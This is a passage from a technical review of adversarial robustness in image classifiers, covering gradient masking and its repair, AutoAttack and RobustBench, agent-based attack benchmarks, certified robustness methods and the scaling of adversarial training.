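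Very large scores have caused false results since then. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. A PGD-style attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but a set of more varied attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

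### Repairing the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three ways a defence's design can make the gradient unreliable. Part of the calculation may be non-differentiable, the defence may use random numbers, or the calculation may be so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back to the image. The group developed a way to recover a usable gradient in each case and tested these methods on defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018.

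Thermometer encoding is a non-differentiable defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, but raising it past 0.7 changes the seventh bit from 0 to 1. The encoding's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds.

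Attackers can get around this problem with a substitute gradient. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, switches included, but calculates the gradient backwards as if each switch were a smooth ramp that rises with the pixel value. Many other defences clean up the image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. These substitute gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real defence, because using the smooth version in both directions worked far less well or not at all.

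Attackers can get around randomised defences by averaging gradients over several random samples. One ImageNet defence rescaled each 299-by-299 image to a random size and padded it at random to 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible versions. An attack computed for one version may fail on another, and the designers wrote that attacking a much larger selection of versions would be computationally impossible. But the attacker doesn't need to try them all. The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, which a modest random sample estimates well. For another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, ten samples per step were enough. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step.

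PixelDefend, which illustrates the problem of vanishing gradients, uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classification. The paper that introduced it dismissed an attack on the whole system because the attack would need too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Attackers got around this by using a substitute gradient, so they did not have to backpropagate through the generative model.

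The drops were large:

| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy after repair of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cropping, compression and similar image transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |

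Seven of the nine defences in the study depended on spoiled gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, since it still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly. The other two defences were the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and a related form of adversarial training. The attackers could not lower the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

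In the second row of the table, PGD training without the encoding gave 47% at the same budget, so the encoding had made adversarial training worse. The designers had trained the network only against an attack that worked poorly on the switches.

Some warning signs were visible beforehand, and checking for such signs takes no new theory and little computing power. A black-box attack had lowered the accuracy of the network in that row to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack, so the white-box attack must have been failing. A gradient attack is equally suspect if one step works better than many, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that it missed. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, any attack should bring accuracy to 0%, because the attacker can replace the whole image.

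The repairs became well known, but defences kept failing. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors examined thirteen defences published since 2018, most of which came with some attempt at an adaptive attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), all thirteen could be broken with similar strategies. One was ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image. Its designers reported 40.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 52.8% when combined with adversarial training. Croce and Hein's standard test gave 18.2% and 26.3% that year. An adaptive attack has to be tailored to each defence, which takes skill and time, and it is usually run first by the defence's own designers, who have the most to lose if it succeeds.

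### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that didn't depend on who ran it. Published guidelines already existed, but even papers that tried to follow them had overestimated robustness. PGD, for example, needs a step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack fixes every setting in advance and runs four attacks, counting an image as correct only if none of them makes the network misclassify it.

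The first, APGD-CE, is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, so one step can cross the whole permitted region. With 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

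The second uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR; "logits" are the class scores). For a correctly classified image, its basic form is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 still gives −0.5, whereas the lead that Carlini and Wagner use would grow from 3 to 3,000. A defence therefore can't disturb this attack just by enlarging its scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims in turn at nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

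The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

One of AutoAttack's four attacks can succeed where another fails. On one network with 93.52% clean accuracy, APGD-CE left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the DLR attack left none. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recent papers, none of which had random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

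PGD-trained networks lost relatively little accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. Three other methods lost far more than that. Feature scattering fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%, adversarial interpolation from 68.7% to 36.45%, and bilateral adversarial training from 66.9% to 26.93%. These three also train on altered images, but they don't find the alterations by using PGD to maximise the loss.

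### What the leaderboard's second column shows

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench built its leaderboard on it. This gave the field a common threat model, a common test and a place to check claimed records. Papers in 2026 still treat AutoAttack as the standard, including *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but not all run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time, which raises scores by about half a point. Comparisons within the paper are still fair, but its scores are harder to compare with those on the leaderboard, where half a point separates third and fourth place.

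The main weakness of a fixed test is that designers can build something it handles badly, usually without meaning to. RobustBench therefore has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure anyone has established with a valid attack, and ranks networks by it. In the April 2026 table, the two columns differ by more than 0.2 points for only five of the 99 entries. All five add something to ordinary adversarial training, such as an unusual component or a second network. Four of them show the problem clearly:

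| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the network it was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operator to a network that has already been adversarially trained. It is based on the idea that small variations of an internal value around its average carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. The operator uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel, a group of related internal values, calculated over the training images. It replaces any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean itself and leaves the rest unchanged. Clean accuracy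 hardly changed, and accuracy under AutoAttack on the leading network rose from 73.71% to 75.28%.

The operator is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this hinders training, which is why they add the operator afterwards. It also hinders attacks. The 73.10% comes from the two APGD attacks with a substitute gradient, the 2018 repair. The paper's abstract gives 75.28% as a new record, which is about two points too high. Since the original network scores 73.71%, no evidence remains that the operator made it more robust. The operator may not have made it less robust either, because the original network may not have been attacked as thoroughly.

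Stable Neural ODE replaces part of a network with a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. Attackers got around it by computing adversarial examples on the ordinary network underneath and transferring them to the defended model. Existing attacks were enough to break k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points, together with one run of APGD-CE, lowered it to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same component reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

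### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Measuring a defence's robustness accurately can take a lot of work, as a more recent case shows. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, published by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan in August 2024, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Separate classifiers make predictions from many of the network's layers. An operation called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

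The claimed robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Many people were also persuaded by the cat-like shapes that appeared when an attacker started from a blank image and pushed the network towards "cat". Robust networks often behave this way, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

That November, four researchers reported that an adaptive attack brought the accuracy close to zero. Fort could not reproduce this. He explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's image instead of the original. The largest change therefore grew from 8/255 after one round to about 16/255 after two and about 24/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255. The four researchers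 acknowledged the mistake in December.

They then joined another group that had been testing the same defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the published code and kept every change within 8/255 of the original image. (This is not the Zhang behind TRADES.) Their results on 100 test images were:

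| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

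The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack, which means that much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. A simple test would have shown that the original evaluation could miss adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

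Fort's own attacks on a larger version, which had classifiers at all 54 layers he used, left it with a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results come from different networks and different attacks, so both may be right, and the defence does seem to provide some robustness. Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. Most of the audience at one of his lectures, given a short list of classes, called an attacked image of a house a road, as the network did. This objection is to the test itself, and it applies to every network on the leaderboard.

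The mistake in the first attack was embarrassing but easy to check, because anyone can measure how far the attacked images are from the originals. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and using a separate program to check them against the original data.

They are also consistent with the point in the 2020 study of thirteen defences that breaking a new defence no longer takes new research ideas, only careful use of known ones. If so, it should be possible to automate the attacks.

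### AI agents as attackers

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models could break defences unaided. They searched ten years of papers and picked out 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to follow. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the originals, a weaker standard than a research paper would use.

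The agent works in four stages, which shows where it gets stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code in the first version of the study, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a suitable form and obtained a gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and PGD on 11. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. But when a gradient existed and pointed the wrong way, the model never found the fix, even though papers explaining it had been public for years.

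In the final version of the study, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and 75%. The newer model thus broke more than twice as many real defences but only slightly more exercises. Both models are now well out of date, so 37% is probably a poor guide to what current agents can do.

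### Why adversarial training survived

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, certification, and randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. For a while, purification with diffusion models, which adds noise to an image and then has a generative model remove it, looked like a fourth. According to Talluri, it failed in 2025 once attackers computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness often enough, even with a majority vote over several purified copies.

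Adversarial training has two advantages here. The finished network has no random step or non-differentiable filter, so standard attacks work on it as intended. Its developers have also attacked it at every training update, usually with PGD, which is hard to disrupt. A defence that only obscures the gradient never undergoes this testing before publication.

The protection from adversarial training comes from the strength of the attack used in training, so the label alone doesn't guarantee robustness. One-step training can collapse, thermometer encoding weakened the attack it was trained on, and feature scattering lost 24 points under AutoAttack. Talluri also cites 2025 work in which TRADES masked gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and balancing weight.

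The best evidence for plain PGD training is how little its robustness estimates have changed. Attackers have had the weights of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network since 2017, and its leaderboard score is still within two points of the original estimate.

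## What can be proved about a network's robustness

Nine years of attacks on one network still can't rule out a better attack, but a proof can. A verification program works through the network's weights and shows that no change within the budget alters the answer for a given image. Such a proof is called a certificate. Certificates and attacks together bound robust accuracy from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack

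The proven lower bound on a network's robust accuracy can be very close to the upper bound found by attacking it. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with 32.24% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies in a range less than half a percentage point wide. The tradeoff was a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also be very far apart. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a network with ten-step PGD that kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. A verification program with up to ten minutes per image could not certify any of the first 500 test images. The program probably missed images on which the network is robust, given how well PGD training has withstood attacks, but the two results still leave the network's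 true robust accuracy uncertain by more than 40 points.

Exact checking is slow because neurons can switch on or off as the input changes. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once it is settled which neurons are on, the network is a weighted sum and the worst change is easy to find. But if 30 neurons could be either on or off within the budget, there are up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. The general problem is NP-complete, so practical programs start with bounds that are quick to calculate and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive.

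### Interval bounds

The cheapest bounds come from interval bound propagation, which pushes a box of inputs through the network:

1. Replace every pixel value with the range the attacker can reach.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, calculate the lowest and highest possible sum. The lowest uses the bottom of the range for inputs with positive weights and the top for inputs with negative weights.
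3. Apply the ReLU to both ends, which turns negative ends into zero.
4. Repeat for each layer.
5. Certify the image if the lowest possible lead of the right class over every other class is above zero.

The result is always safe, but it can be much too cautious. Suppose an attacker can change each of two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, by up to 0.1, so that x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the other computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. Suppose the lead of the right class is the first neuron minus the second, minus 0.1.

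Interval arithmetic puts the lead between 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it can't certify the input. But the lead actually equals 2x₂ − 0.1, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and never reaches zero. The bound of −0.1 requires x₁ to be 0.4 in the first neuron and 0.6 in the second at the same time. The method allows this because it computes each neuron's range separately, without tracking that both neurons depend on the same x₁.

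The error compounds with depth. If each further layer takes the sum and the difference, and all the neurons stay on, the computed ranges are twice as wide as the true ones after two layers, four times as wide after four, and 32 times as wide after ten.

### Training a network to be provable

This method produces almost no certificates for an ordinary network, so developers train networks for which the bounds stay tight. PGD training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack may have missed the worst change. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, calculated from the lowest possible leads in step 5.

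Tighter bounds than intervals exist, and one might expect them to be better for training. They have mostly produced worse networks. De Palma attributes this to the way the loss changes with the weights, which is smoother and more continuous for the loosest bounds. Pure interval training also costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods mix the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval loss

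In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a second network, the student. They replace the first term of the training loss with one that trains the student to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean version. The interval term keeps the student's robustness provable, and a slower program that splits the proof into cases does the final certification. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the student reached 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher, which has the same architecture, reached 41.99% under AutoAttack, but when the same program was run on the teacher, it certified none of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each.

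The student therefore lost about five points of attack-tested robustness and about 20 points of clean accuracy (53.69% against 73.55%) in exchange for provable robustness. Plain interval training had 35.28% certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, so at this budget the refinements added only about half a point of certified accuracy, along with five points of clean accuracy. They helped much more at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 55.99% to 65.08%.

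### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, avoids looking inside the network. The size of the majority determines how far an attacker would have to move the image to change the result. Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for this vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise:

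R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified ℓ2 radius and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes over all possible noise, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. The runner-up's share is at most 1 − p_A, so developers often set p_B to that value, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

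*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Classify 100 copies of the image with noise of σ = 0.25, and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's true share that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
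4. Abstain if the bound is below one half. Otherwise, calculate R.

Suppose the candidate is "cat" and gets 9,900 of the 10,000 votes. The lower bound on its share is about 98.65%, Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.21, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.21 ≈ 0.55. A unanimous vote would give a radius of only 0.80, because the lower bound on the share would still be below 100%. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius would be 0.95.

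The formula is derived from the network that would be easiest to fool among those with this vote share. That network has a straight boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to the attacker's change. If 98.65% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 2.21 standard deviations from the image. An attacker who moves the image by that distance puts it on the boundary, where the vote splits evenly. For any other network with the same vote share, the attacker must move the image at least as far.

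Because the proof makes no assumption about the network, it works for networks far too large for interval bounds. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify, so clean accuracy fell from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. The certificates apply to the vote, not to the network on its own, and each one takes thousands of passes through the network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved the method, raising certified accuracy on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

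### The best certified figures

Most of the recent ℓ2 records come from a third method, which limits how much the network can amplify any change to its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains it using the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can multiply the distance between two inputs when it computes their scores. An ℓ2 change of length r can shrink the top class's lead by at most √2 · L · r, so the certified radius is the lead divided by √2 · L. Calculating this radius takes only one pass through the network.

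Ordinary networks have a very large L, so even a big lead guarantees only a small radius. Brau and colleagues plot a CIFAR-10 example in which an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Designers get L = 1 by building every layer so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs.

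Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to 512 million weights on CIFAR-10 and two billion on ImageNet. Their results appear below with those of Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, who hold the highest certified figure here for the standard ℓ∞ budget:

| Test | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
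|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Altstidl and colleagues | 54.75% | – | 41.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

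Where a row has no attack result, clean accuracy is the upper bound. The 81.7% is not directly comparable with the leading attack-tested score of 73.71%, because the budgets are very different. The first is for changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 36/255, while the second allows every value to change by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times as large. On ImageNet, the 2019 voting classifier's 37% at ℓ2 1.0 is well above the two-billion-weight network's 22.4%, although the newer network's certificate holds with certainty and needs only one pass.

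At ℓ∞ 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 32 points below the best accuracy under attack. The gap exists because the networks that can be certified are much less accurate, while the most accurate networks can't be certified in any reasonable time, so it is not evidence that the leader's 73.71% is too high. Uncertainty about the certifiable networks adds very little to the gap, since the certified accuracy of Melis and colleagues' network and its accuracy under attack differ by less than a point.

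More data has helped certified accuracy less than it helped adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues added up to ten million generated images and found little further gain in certified accuracy beyond one million, largely regardless of network size. When Hu and colleagues trained with generated images, however, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%, so the earlier plateau may be partly due to the networks of the time.

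### Limits of the proof methods

Smoothing works much less well for ℓ∞ budgets. The usual approach is to convert an ℓ2 certificate, a method that *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits to Yang and colleagues. With d input values, an ℓ2 radius of R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.55 in the example covers changes of up to 2.5/255. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, so even if all 10,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be at least 0.54, more than half the brightness range. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, σ would have to be about 3.8.

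Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. This partly offsets the problem for large photographs but doesn't help with the small images in CIFAR-10. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve the problem either. Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all proved versions of this in 2020.

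These theorems concern what one can infer from a vote count. Many different networks produce the same count, and the certificate has to hold for all of them, including one with a straight decision boundary in the worst place. A particular network may be robust to much larger perturbations. Altstidl and colleagues used a different method to reach a certified accuracy of 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so high dimension doesn't prevent networks from being ℓ∞ robust or prevent us from proving that they are.

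Interval bounds can be loose even for functions as simple as the larger of two numbers. A ReLU network can compute max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so does their maximum, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that rearranging the network can't fully remove this kind of looseness, even with the tightest convex bounds that treat each neuron separately. Splitting the problem into cases would correct the calculated range.

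This may partly explain why the best ℓ∞ result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, a design that sorts values directly and has a known Lipschitz constant. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations in certified training at this budget. But his PGD-trained network was also a ReLU network and kept 41.62% accuracy under attack, so the limitation seems to be in what can be proved about ReLU networks.

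### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Researchers can check correctness on test images because they have the labels. A deployed classifier has no labels, and it can issue a valid certificate around a wrong answer or around an image that someone has already attacked.

The program that issues the certificates can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a model, built by Tobler and colleagues, that a published program certified on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on more digits than that figure allows. A standard way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and every certified radius too large. Running an attack on certified images is an easy check, since a single success within the certified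 radius means the program is wrong.

Even a correct certificate covers only the stated budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at ℓ2 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 21.0%. These results are consistent because the ℓ∞ attack allows much larger changes than the certificate covers. Rotating an image may change it by more than either budget allows.

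## How robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74%, and what the next points cost

All the leading scores at the standard CIFAR-10 budget come from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues set the starting point, and TRADES raised it. Groups led by Yair Carmon, Sven Gowal, Zekai Wang and ShengYun Peng made most of the later progress, and Bartoldson and colleagues have held first place on RobustBench since 2024. These are the main steps on the leaderboard:

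| Year | Network | Main change | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | New loss, early stopping | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, weight averaging | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | Better generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
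| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | More images, more computation | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES score is for its slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

The leaderboard has had no newer entries for some time. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) compiled in July 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024. The best published score, about 75%, comes from outside the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

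### What raised the record

Early stopping accounts for much of the nine-point jump attributed to TRADES in the table. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early, and their network has 53.42% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, slightly more than the TRADES network, although it is also wider than that network.

Carmon and colleagues gained more than six points by training on extra photographs with machine-made labels. Rice and colleagues also added such photographs a year later. Carmon's network had fewer layers than the TRADES network, so size can't explain the gain.

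Gowal and colleagues changed several things at once, but the leaderboard lists several versions of their network, which helps separate the causes. All are WideResNets, a standard convolutional design whose name gives its depth and width. With extra photographs, their WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.76%, about three points above Carmon's network of the same design. That gain came from the training procedure, which included a longer schedule and a running average of the weights. Moving to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 added another three points. Without the extra photographs, the large network scored only 57.14%, barely above the 56.82% of a WideResNet-34-20, so the larger size was worthwhile only with more training images.

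Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in a more systematic experiment, reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained 320 networks with different sizes, losses, attack lengths and training schedules. When the networks were trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference. Adding a million generated images shrank those differences and made network size matter more.

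### Images from generative models

Suitable extra photographs are hard to find, so developers now generate images instead. They train a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. To produce an image of a frog, for example, the model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The developers choose what each image should show, so they already know its label.

The leaderboard has results for the same design, WideResNet-70-16, with different extra images:

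| Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Unlabelled photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, better diffusion model (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training procedures also differ between rows, so the table doesn't exactly isolate the effect of the images. Even so, using a hundred times as many images from the 2021 generators added about two points, while using half that many from a better generator added more than four.

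Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the mix of training images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, their network was 56.85% accurate when trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs, 73.77% when nine out of ten training images were generated, and 73.56% when all of them were.

It's a little odd that this works so well, because the diffusion model was trained only on photographs the classifier could also have used. The most likely explanation is that robust overfitting is much weaker when most of the training images are new. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) suggest in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that image quality may matter less than people have assumed. They cite evidence that generated images are also easier to classify than real ones.

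*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) raises the possibility that the generated images resemble the test photographs too closely. Robustness rose most on the test images that had the most similar generated images. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. This is not a usable training method, because choosing that 1% requires knowing the test images in advance. But if the similarity has a large effect, part of the rise since 2021 would not carry over to new photographs of the same ten kinds of object.

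### A formula for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much a larger network, more images and better images would each contribute to robust accuracy. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once. The group also varied image quality, partly by giving a diffusion model fewer steps to remove the noise.

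They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match. Five denoising steps gave an FID of 35.54, twenty steps gave 1.82, and the best generator reached 1.65.

Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the FID, written F here. With the published constants, it comes to

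loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The last term depends on neither, so it is the value the loss approaches with unlimited computation, and it is higher when the images are worse.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula in two stages. They used runs on images from the best generator to find the five constants that apply when F is 0, and then used three other sets of images to find the two exponents on (1 + F). The fitted formula also predicted the losses on two sets of images not used in the fitting. They left out networks with fewer than 100 million weights that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicts. Including them changed the constants only slightly.

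The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5, so a second formula is needed to turn it into accuracy. For this they fitted a straight line to their own runs:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

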